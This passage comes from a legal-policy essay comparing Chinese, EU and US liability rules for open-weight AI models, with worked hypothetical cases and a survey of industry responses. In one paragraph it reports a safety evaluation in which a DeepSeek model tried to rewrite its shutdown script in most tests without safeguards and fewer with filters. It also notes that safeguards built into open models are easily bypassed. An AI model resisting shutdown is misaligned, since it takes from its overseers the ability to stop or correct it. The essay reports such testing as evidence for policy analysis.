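| Ordinary tort (Article 44) | The place of the tortious act, unless both sides habitually live in the same country or agree on a law afterwards |
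| Product liability (Article 45) | The victim's habitual residence, unless the victim chooses the defendant's principal place of business or the place of the damage |
| Violation of personality rights online (Article 46) | The victim's habitual residence |
| Infringement of intellectual property (Article 50) | The country where the claimant seeks protection, unless both sides later choose the court's own law |

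Suppose the rental chatbot generates a false statement that a landlord living in Munich was convicted of fraud, and the landlord sues the Hangzhou laboratory in Hangzhou. The judge would apply German law. The open-source provision would then not apply, because it guides judges in applying Chinese statutes such as the Civil Code. If the landlord instead lived in Shanghai and owned a flat in Munich, Chinese law would apply even if the chatbot ran in Germany.

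The developer has its best chance of using the exemption in an ordinary tort case. Suppose a fraudster in Munich uses a free voice model to trick a German company into paying a false invoice. The company would argue that the tort took place in Munich, where the fraudster made the call and the company lost its money, while the developer would argue that its own act took place in Hangzhou, where it published the model. If the judge accepted the developer's argument, the open-source provision could protect it even though all the harm occurred abroad.

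The product liability rule favours the victim, and *P.R. China's First Statute on Choice of Law* describes protecting weaker parties as a general aim of the statute. But if the defendant does no business in the victim's country, the court applies the law of the defendant's principal place of business or of the place of the damage. The rule does not specify who chooses between them. A laboratory with no German customers could therefore argue for Chinese law, and a judge would have to decide whether putting free weights on an international hosting site is "business activity" in Germany.

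Under Article 8, the judge uses Chinese law to classify the claim. The Hangzhou Internet Court treated a chatbot's output as a service, so a claim by a German injured by a chatbot's bad advice would probably come under the ordinary tort rule.

A developer facing foreign law has a few other arguments, but most are weak. Chinese law replaces foreign law that would harm China's public interest, but no-fault liability for defective products is unlikely to meet that test because China has it too. China's mandatory rules also apply directly, but a policy document that lets judges refuse relief is unlikely to count as one. The most practical argument is that Chinese law applies if the court cannot establish what the foreign law is, though that should rarely happen with German law.

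### What would a foreign court do?

The Opinions do not bind a German court, which uses European rules to decide which country's law applies. For product liability, the EU's Rome II Regulation usually leads to the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was on sale there. If the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen that the product would be sold there, the law of the defendant's own country applies instead. If that country is China, a German judge would have to apply Chinese law and might read the Opinions to learn how Chinese courts understand it.

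Few laboratories will be able to use this route. One that publishes an English model card on a site with users worldwide will struggle to show that it did not foresee German users.

### The new European rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it comes on a device, as a download or through the cloud. It names AI systems, and their developers count as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault.

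The Directive has been in force since 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December" 2026, and the old directive covered those placed before that date, so neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. A correction published in the EU's official journal in May, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), changed the new rules to cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

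The Bundestag scheduled its vote on Germany's law modernising product liability for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law passed that week, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria is late; as of 4 December, its government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

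The starting date matters for models already online. If the Hangzhou laboratory put its model on the European market in 2025, the old rules would still apply to that release, and lawyers long disagreed about whether those rules covered software. The laboratory could not count on this for long, because a new version would be a new product if it changed the model enough, and a court might treat each later download as a separate supply.

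The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course ...". The Chinese exemption looks similar, but a Chinese court would probably ask whether the supplier earned anything from licensing the release, while a European court has to ask whether the release was part of a business. A free release can still be commercial under the Directive, whose preamble gives the example of free products in a sponsoring campaign.

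A university that publishes a model for other researchers should be safe from liability. Under the preamble, uploading software to an open repository is not in itself commercial, and supply by a non-profit organisation usually isn't either. Supply for a price is commercial. So is supply in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

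The difficult case is a company like Zhipu, which released GLM-5.3-Flash for free to attract users to its paid service. Zhipu could point out that it takes neither money nor data for the download. It could add that if every company with something to sell counted as acting commercially, the exclusion would protect few developers besides volunteers, universities and charities. But the sponsoring example fits Zhipu's strategy well. The preamble to another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, also treats an intention to make money from related services as a sign of commercial activity, and a court could apply the same reasoning. Zhipu would be wise to assume that its releases are commercial.

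Even then, the Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses or violations of privacy, so neither the landlord nor a singer whose voice someone had cloned could use it. They would need to claim under ordinary national law, which usually requires proving fault.

### The AI Act's relief for open models

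The EU's AI Act regulates developers but does not itself provide compensation. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with large exceptions, such as high-risk systems. In *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, Kazeeva (2026) finds the exemptions very limited in practice. She also criticises the Act for not defining open-source AI systems precisely, which she thinks encourages companies to release systems that are only "openish".

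A separate rule, Article 53(2), exempts developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must let people use, change and redistribute the model, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer must still have a policy on complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

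The relief does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which the largest Chinese models may well exceed.

The relief is also meant for models that the developer does not monetise. The European Commission's guidelines, first published in July 2025, exclude licences that require some users to buy a separate commercial licence or that restrict use above a certain number of users. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify because of the revenue conditions in its licence. GLM-5.3-Flash's licence has no such condition, but it is less clear whether selling hosted access to the model counts as monetising it.

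Kazeeva reports that the EU's Digital Omnibus has moved the deadlines for most of the Act from August 2026 to 2027 and 2028. The delay probably won't help Chinese developers with the duties for general-purpose models, which started in August 2025.

### The Chinese and European tests compared

| | Code-module exemption | Product Liability Directive | AI Act, Article 53(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be free? | The release | The release, which must also be outside any commercial activity | The licence, and the developer must not monetise the model |
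| Do whole models qualify? | Probably not | Probably, if the release is open enough | Yes, unless they have systemic risk |
| What must the developer disclose? | Functions and safety risks | Source code, but no account of risks | Weights, architecture and use, plus a summary of training data |
| Is relief automatic? | No, the court "may" grant it | Yes | Yes, but only from some regulatory duties |

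The Chinese test for free release is easier for a company to meet than the European one. DeepSeek charges nothing for V4-Pro's weights, so the download probably counts as free in China. In Europe, DeepSeek's paid service could make the same download commercial.

The Directive's exclusion covers whole models more readily than the Chinese exemption does, because it has no equivalent of the phrase "some code modules". A claimant could still object that an open-weight model is not open-source software, since the preamble describes software "whereby the source code is openly shared" and developers often keep their training code private. A developer might respond that weights are information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. That argument is weak for a model that runs and controls something, because the harm comes from running it.

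A volunteer who publishes a module without disclosing its dangers loses the Chinese exemption but keeps the European exclusion. A commercial developer that explains the risks well might be fully protected in China and still be liable in Europe. Under the Directive, the way a developer presents a product affects how much safety the public can expect, but warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe.

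A European judge who finds that the software was open-source and non-commercial must dismiss the product liability claim, however careless the developer was, while a Chinese judge can refuse the exemption even to a developer who met every condition. If the Chinese judge grants it, though, the exemption covers every kind of tort claim over another person's misuse, including defamation. The European exclusion does not block ordinary fault claims.

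A company with a paid service may therefore have better protection in China, while a university has more certainty in Europe.

### The United States

The United States has no equivalent federal exemption. Product liability there is mostly state law, and strict liability generally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, so a hobbyist faces less risk than a company that gives models away to win customers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida in 2025 allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed, including one against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The parties later agreed to settle. The ruling did not concern an open model, but it shows that a court may let a claimant sue the company whose model is used in someone else's product.

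States are also passing their own AI laws. 植德's July digest lists an Illinois law on AI safety measures that the governor signed that month. Such a law is more likely to add to developers' duties than to protect them from compensation claims.

### A Chinese model in a German kitchen robot

Suppose a company in Stuttgart downloads the Hangzhou laboratory's newest model, released under the MIT licence in January 2027, and builds it into a kitchen robot. The model misidentifies a customer's hand as a handle, and the robot burns her. She lives in Leipzig and claims €50,000.

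Her claim against the Stuttgart company is strong. The company put the robot on the market and is liable for defects in its components, including a free model that someone else trained. It cannot defend itself by blaming the laboratory.

Whether the laboratory is liable depends on why it released the model. If it is a university institute with nothing to sell, the exclusion applies. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the government bill behind the new German law, states expressly that the maker of a non-commercial open-source component is not liable alongside the manufacturer. The Stuttgart company would then bear the €50,000 alone.

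If the laboratory is a company that uses free models to attract paying customers, it may count as the manufacturer of a defective component. It would then be jointly liable, so the customer could collect the whole €50,000 from either company. The MIT disclaimer would not protect the laboratory from her claim, because the Directive does not let anyone exclude liability to an injured person by contract. In China, the laboratory probably would not count as a producer. Even if it had been careless, it would normally owe only its own share under Article 1172 of the Civil Code.

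The laboratory could still argue that its model was not defective, since nobody should expect a general model to handle hot pans safely without further work. It could also try to prove that the danger came from the robot's design, because the Stuttgart company let a language model control boiling liquids without a separate sensor for hands. A model card that described the model's weakness at recognising hands would support both arguments but not settle them. If the Stuttgart company had fine-tuned the model, the laboratory could try to show that the defect probably did not exist when it released the original.

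The German bill divides the loss between the two companies mainly according to who caused it. If a court assigned 80% to the Stuttgart company and the customer had collected everything from it, the company could seek €10,000 from the laboratory. The MIT disclaimer might affect that claim, since the Stuttgart company accepted the licence. The Directive expressly allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software maker. A small laboratory that wants this protection would be safer with a clear written promise than with the licence's standard text.

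The customer could also sue the university institute for negligence under the German Civil Code, because the exclusion affects only product liability. As the Bundesregierung explains, such a claim requires a breach of a duty of care and fault. She might succeed if the institute knew about the problem with hands and hid it. The Opinions would not bind the German judge, but the tests and warnings that support a defence in China would also help the institute show that it took care.

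The customer may find it easier to win against the laboratory than to collect the money. China and Germany have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments, so unless the laboratory has assets in Europe, she would have to persuade a Chinese court to recognise the German judgment. She would do better to sue the Stuttgart company. If a company in Shenzhen had built the robot instead, she could sue the European importer, which is liable in the same way as the manufacturer.

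## Is the exemption good policy, and how have developers and lawyers responded?

People use Chinese open models so widely that even a modest change in developers' liability could affect many businesses and injured people. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai said the company had released more than 470 open Qwen models. Users had downloaded them over 4 billion times and built more than 330,000 derivative models, as 金 reported in *乌镇峰会，何以“开源”* (2026).

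Download counts are higher than the number of users, because one company may download the same model hundreds of times. Still, if one download in a million led to a claim, Alibaba would face 4,000 claims.

Much depends on later developers, who have made about 700 derivatives for every model that Alibaba released. *潮声丨开源，如何站上AI时代的C位？* (吴, 周 and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, the engineer Gao Xuetian, who started in 2024 when a compressed version of Qwen1.5 kept printing exclamation marks. Gao fine-tuned the model and shared the result on ModelScope, and has since published 179 models there, with 7.2 million downloads. The court left it unclear whether later developers such as Gao can receive the special relief.

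The table gives other figures from the same two articles.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chinese share of open-model downloads worldwide, spring 2026 | 41% |
| Open models on ModelScope | 270,000 |
| Developers on ModelScope | 33 million |
| Weekly use of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash through OpenRouter, 19–25 October | 33.6 trillion tokens |
| Active Chinese open-source projects of all kinds, 2025 | 4.25 million, up 40.6% in a year |

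OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface, so its figure measures use of hosted models rather than downloads. The last row comes from the OpenAtom Foundation, which supports open-source projects in China. That row includes much ordinary software, and the code-module exemption fits ordinary software better than complete models.

### Official support, with conditions

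The court issued the Opinions when official support for open source was strong. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that China must encourage it, and the organisers in Wuzhen put "open source" first in their official theme. The court noted in its announcement that China's current five-year plan also calls for rules on the responsibilities of AI developers, operators and users.

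The government has strategic reasons for this support. *从代码开源到权重开放* (2026), published in a Chinese academic journal before the Opinions were issued, argues that open weights help China offset restrictions on computing power and adapt models to domestic chips more quickly.

But official support has limits. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's speech contained four views on AI development. The first included openness, while the second called for risk awareness, security and control. Webster concludes that China has not decided how to balance the two.

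The government has also considered limiting which Chinese AI models foreigners can use. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The same month, Xinmei Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reported analysts' warnings that regulation might soon change. A proposal for new export controls followed in October. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply, though it was not doing so.

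These plans affect the policy argument because the exemption covers only civil liability. Regulators could decide what companies may publish, and courts could be lenient about what they do publish. This division of labour would be sensible if regulators checked dangerous models before release. The 2023 generative AI measures currently leave a gap because they do not apply to a company that only publishes weights.

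### The case for the exemption

Zhao Jingwu argues that heavy liability after the event would discourage open collaboration. He also thinks the provision prevents liability from spreading too far among the many people involved in an open-source project.

The economics of free software support this argument. A company with a million paying customers that expects to pay 1 million yuan in compensation can cover this by adding one yuan to each customer's price. A developer who charges nothing can't do this and may stop publishing.

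Much of the benefit from an open release also goes to strangers. In Uganda, a non-profit used Qwen to build a model covering 68 African languages, according to 金. In Ningbo, a new robotics institute uses open models so it can spend more on robots that inspect dangerous cargo, 吴 and colleagues report. If developers had to pay for the harm strangers cause while receiving little of this benefit, they would publish too little.

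This argument is strongest for volunteers like Gao and weaker for large companies, which can pay compensation from other income and gain customers from their free releases.

Shen Weixing told CCTV News that failing to develop is itself the greatest danger, and compared legal rules to a seat belt that lets the industry move fast. Slow development can do harm, for instance if a useful medical tool arrives a year late. But a judge cannot work out from this how much testing to expect, since a week of safety tests would hardly stop a company from developing anything.

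Xiao Youdan mainly argues that the court has made the boundaries of liability clearer. He told 安 that the Opinions are the first from China's highest court to set different responsibilities for developers, providers and users along the AI supply chain.

Unclear responsibility puts off customers. John Higgins, who chairs an international association on AI governance, told the Wuzhen conference that a friend at a bank was anxious about using open models, not knowing where the training data came from, how the developers had trained the models or what hidden problems they might have. Higgins added that when many people build something together, it is hard to find one party to hold responsible, according to 陈's *数智新侠影* (2026).

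The Opinions would make clear that the bank is responsible for a chatbot it runs itself, but the bank still could not find out what was in the training data.

Zhao Jingwu also thinks that recognising open-source licences aligns the law with how technical communities govern themselves, though this does little for bystanders.

### Would developers still make their releases safer?

Supporters of the exemption point out that developers cannot control later use. Critics can use the same fact to argue for more care before release, and comments by Liu Dayiheng, the Alibaba researcher who leads the Qwen language model project, lend them some support. Liu acknowledged at Wuzhen that developers cannot withdraw an open model or patch it at will once people have copies. He added that open models lack external protection, so their safety depends on what the developer built in, which other developers can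 easily bypass. His admission carries weight because he has strong reason to defend open releases.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite its shutdown script. The model did so 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with external filters active. A company that downloads the weights has to supply such filters itself. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, similarly sees the popularity of Chinese open models as evidence that safeguards controlled by developers have limits.

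To qualify for the code-module exemption, a supplier must explain the risks but need not reduce them. An example with invented figures shows how this could weaken the supplier's incentive to take care.

Suppose a developer gives away a voice-cloning module, and its misuse would cost other people 1,000,000 yuan. A clear warning costs 5,000 yuan to write and prevents 50,000 of that loss, because some websites act on it. A built-in consent check costs another 60,000 yuan and prevents a further 300,000. Assume that, under ordinary fault liability, a court would find the developer careless for leaving out the check and make the developer pay 10% of the remaining loss.

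| | Warning only | Warning and consent check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to other people | 950,000 yuan | 650,000 yuan |
| Developer's total cost if the warning guarantees the exemption | 5,000 yuan | 65,000 yuan |
| Developer's total cost under ordinary fault liability | 100,000 yuan | 65,000 yuan |

If the warning guaranteed the exemption, the developer would save 60,000 yuan by leaving out the check, and other people would lose an extra 300,000 yuan. Under ordinary fault liability, the developer would save 35,000 yuan by including the check.

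However, a judge "may" refuse the exemption, so a developer that leaves out the check saves 60,000 yuan but risks paying 95,000. On these figures, adding the check makes financial sense only if the developer thinks the chance of refusal is above about 63%. In practice, the incentive to add the check would be weaker under either rule, because many injured people never sue.

The best reply is that safeguards in open software may not achieve much. If fraudsters can delete the consent check in an afternoon, the check might prevent only 30,000 yuan of loss. A reasonable developer would not spend 60,000 yuan on it, so injured people would lose very little because of the exemption.

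The argument depends largely on which precautions still work after a model is released. A filter in the program code is easy to remove. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer, though someone can still add it back through fine-tuning. Testing is also still useful, because a developer can use the results to delay or cancel a release. Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said at Wuzhen that the company was looking for ways to make open models safer by analysing them and limiting what they can do. If that research succeeds, developers who take no precautions will be harder to excuse.

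A second reply is that openness improves safety. Liu thinks more people will look for a model's flaws if researchers around the world can examine and attack it. Feng Wen, the chief architect of MiniMax, said that companies adapting open models also work together on the safety problems of their own industries. This benefit is real, but it comes after release. Fixing a flaw can help users who install the repaired version, but it does not help people harmed by users who keep the old one.

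These arguments favour a narrow exemption. A warning about ordinary code helps a great deal, because skilled users can read the code, check what it does and repair it themselves. They cannot do this with a complete model's weights, so the developer's testing matters much more. Keeping complete models under the balancing rule is therefore better policy.

### Profit and certainty

人民法院报 reported that the adjudication committee wanted to curb AI companies' drive for profit, an aim that does not fit easily with a generous exemption. Xu Yunlong, a researcher at a Zhejiang institute, suggested to 吴 and colleagues that free releases are partly marketing for paid services. If so, it seems unfair for third parties to bear the losses, particularly when nobody can find the person who misused the software.

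One could answer that these companies already face liability for the services they sell. A rule based on a company's wealth would also be crude, because a large company's free text-splitting routine is no more dangerous than a student's.

A better solution would be to expect precautions in proportion to what each supplier can reasonably do. Alibaba can run thousands of tests before releasing a model, while Gao may only be able to compare a few hundred answers before and after fine-tuning. Judges already consider what was technically possible when they assess fault under Article 3, and they could do the same when deciding whether to grant the exemption, without new legislation.

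This would make it even harder for developers to predict how a discretionary rule will apply. A volunteer may not be able to afford a lawsuit to find out whether the exemption applies, so the threat of a claim could discourage them from publishing even if they would win.

The complaints about weak safety incentives and uncertainty call for opposite remedies. An automatic exemption would reassure volunteers but remove a reason to spend money on the consent check. Giving judges more discretion would preserve that reason but make the result harder to predict. The court could reduce this conflict by making relief nearly automatic for ordinary free code and reserving closer scrutiny for complete models and tools that copy faces or voices.

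程 defends the Opinions partly by arguing that certainty protects a fast-moving technology, but also writes that individual cases will set the real boundaries. Reference cases could therefore make the exemption much more useful. The court could start with a case about a free code library whose developer warned of the flaw that an attacker later exploited, because most supporters and critics would probably agree on the result.

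### Responses since September

The most substantial change by a named developer came on 3 December, when DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on managing serious risks. According to ChinaTechNews, the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but will approve hosted and downloadable versions separately, so approval for hosting will not automatically qualify a model for open release.

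DeepSeek will compare each model with the strongest open model available and with leading closed models. The first comparison can show how much danger a release would add. If fraudsters can already download an equally good voice model, another one may give them little extra help. But if many companies each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the available models could become much more dangerous even though no single release adds much risk.

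There is no good evidence that the Opinions prompted this policy. DeepSeek published it three months after the Opinions, but only about a week after Concordia AI's evaluation. The policy could still matter in court. Under the balancing rule, DeepSeek could use records of a careful review as evidence of its safety measures. If it skipped the review or released a model that had failed it, an injured person could use the policy to show what DeepSeek considered necessary.

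At Wuzhen, Liu said that limiting models alone could not solve the problem, and called for more laws, industry standards and technical infrastructure. He also doubted the common practice of grading models by capability, because people may overlook what a model could do. In 陈's account, none of the speakers mentioned the Opinions. It is unclear whether Moonshot, Zhipu or the OpenAtom Foundation has taken a public position on the open-source provision.

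Lawyers have concentrated on what companies should do next. You Yunting predicted that developers would update their licences, but it is unclear whether they have. A company can change a licence or model card without announcing it, so testing his prediction would require comparing dated versions of the files. Zhao, writing for privacy and AI governance professionals, did not discuss the open-source provision, but her broader advice still applies to open releases: a company's safeguards, technical records and handling of complaints may later affect whether a court finds it liable.

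Academic criticism of open weights predates the Opinions. *从代码开源到权重开放* argues that open-weight licences depart from the spirit of open source and that the name no longer fits. If so, the court should be wary of giving every open-weight release the lenience that people associate with traditional open-source software. The article recommends a combination of legal rules, infrastructure and community governance, so it does not reject open weights.

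It is also unclear whether any court has applied the open-source provision yet. Most of the commentary appeared within days of its release, too early to discuss a judgment. Chinese courts normally have six months to decide a civil case at first instance under the ordinary procedure, and can extend that period. A claim filed on 7 September could therefore still be undecided in March 2027, although a court could have applied the provision sooner in a case that was already pending.
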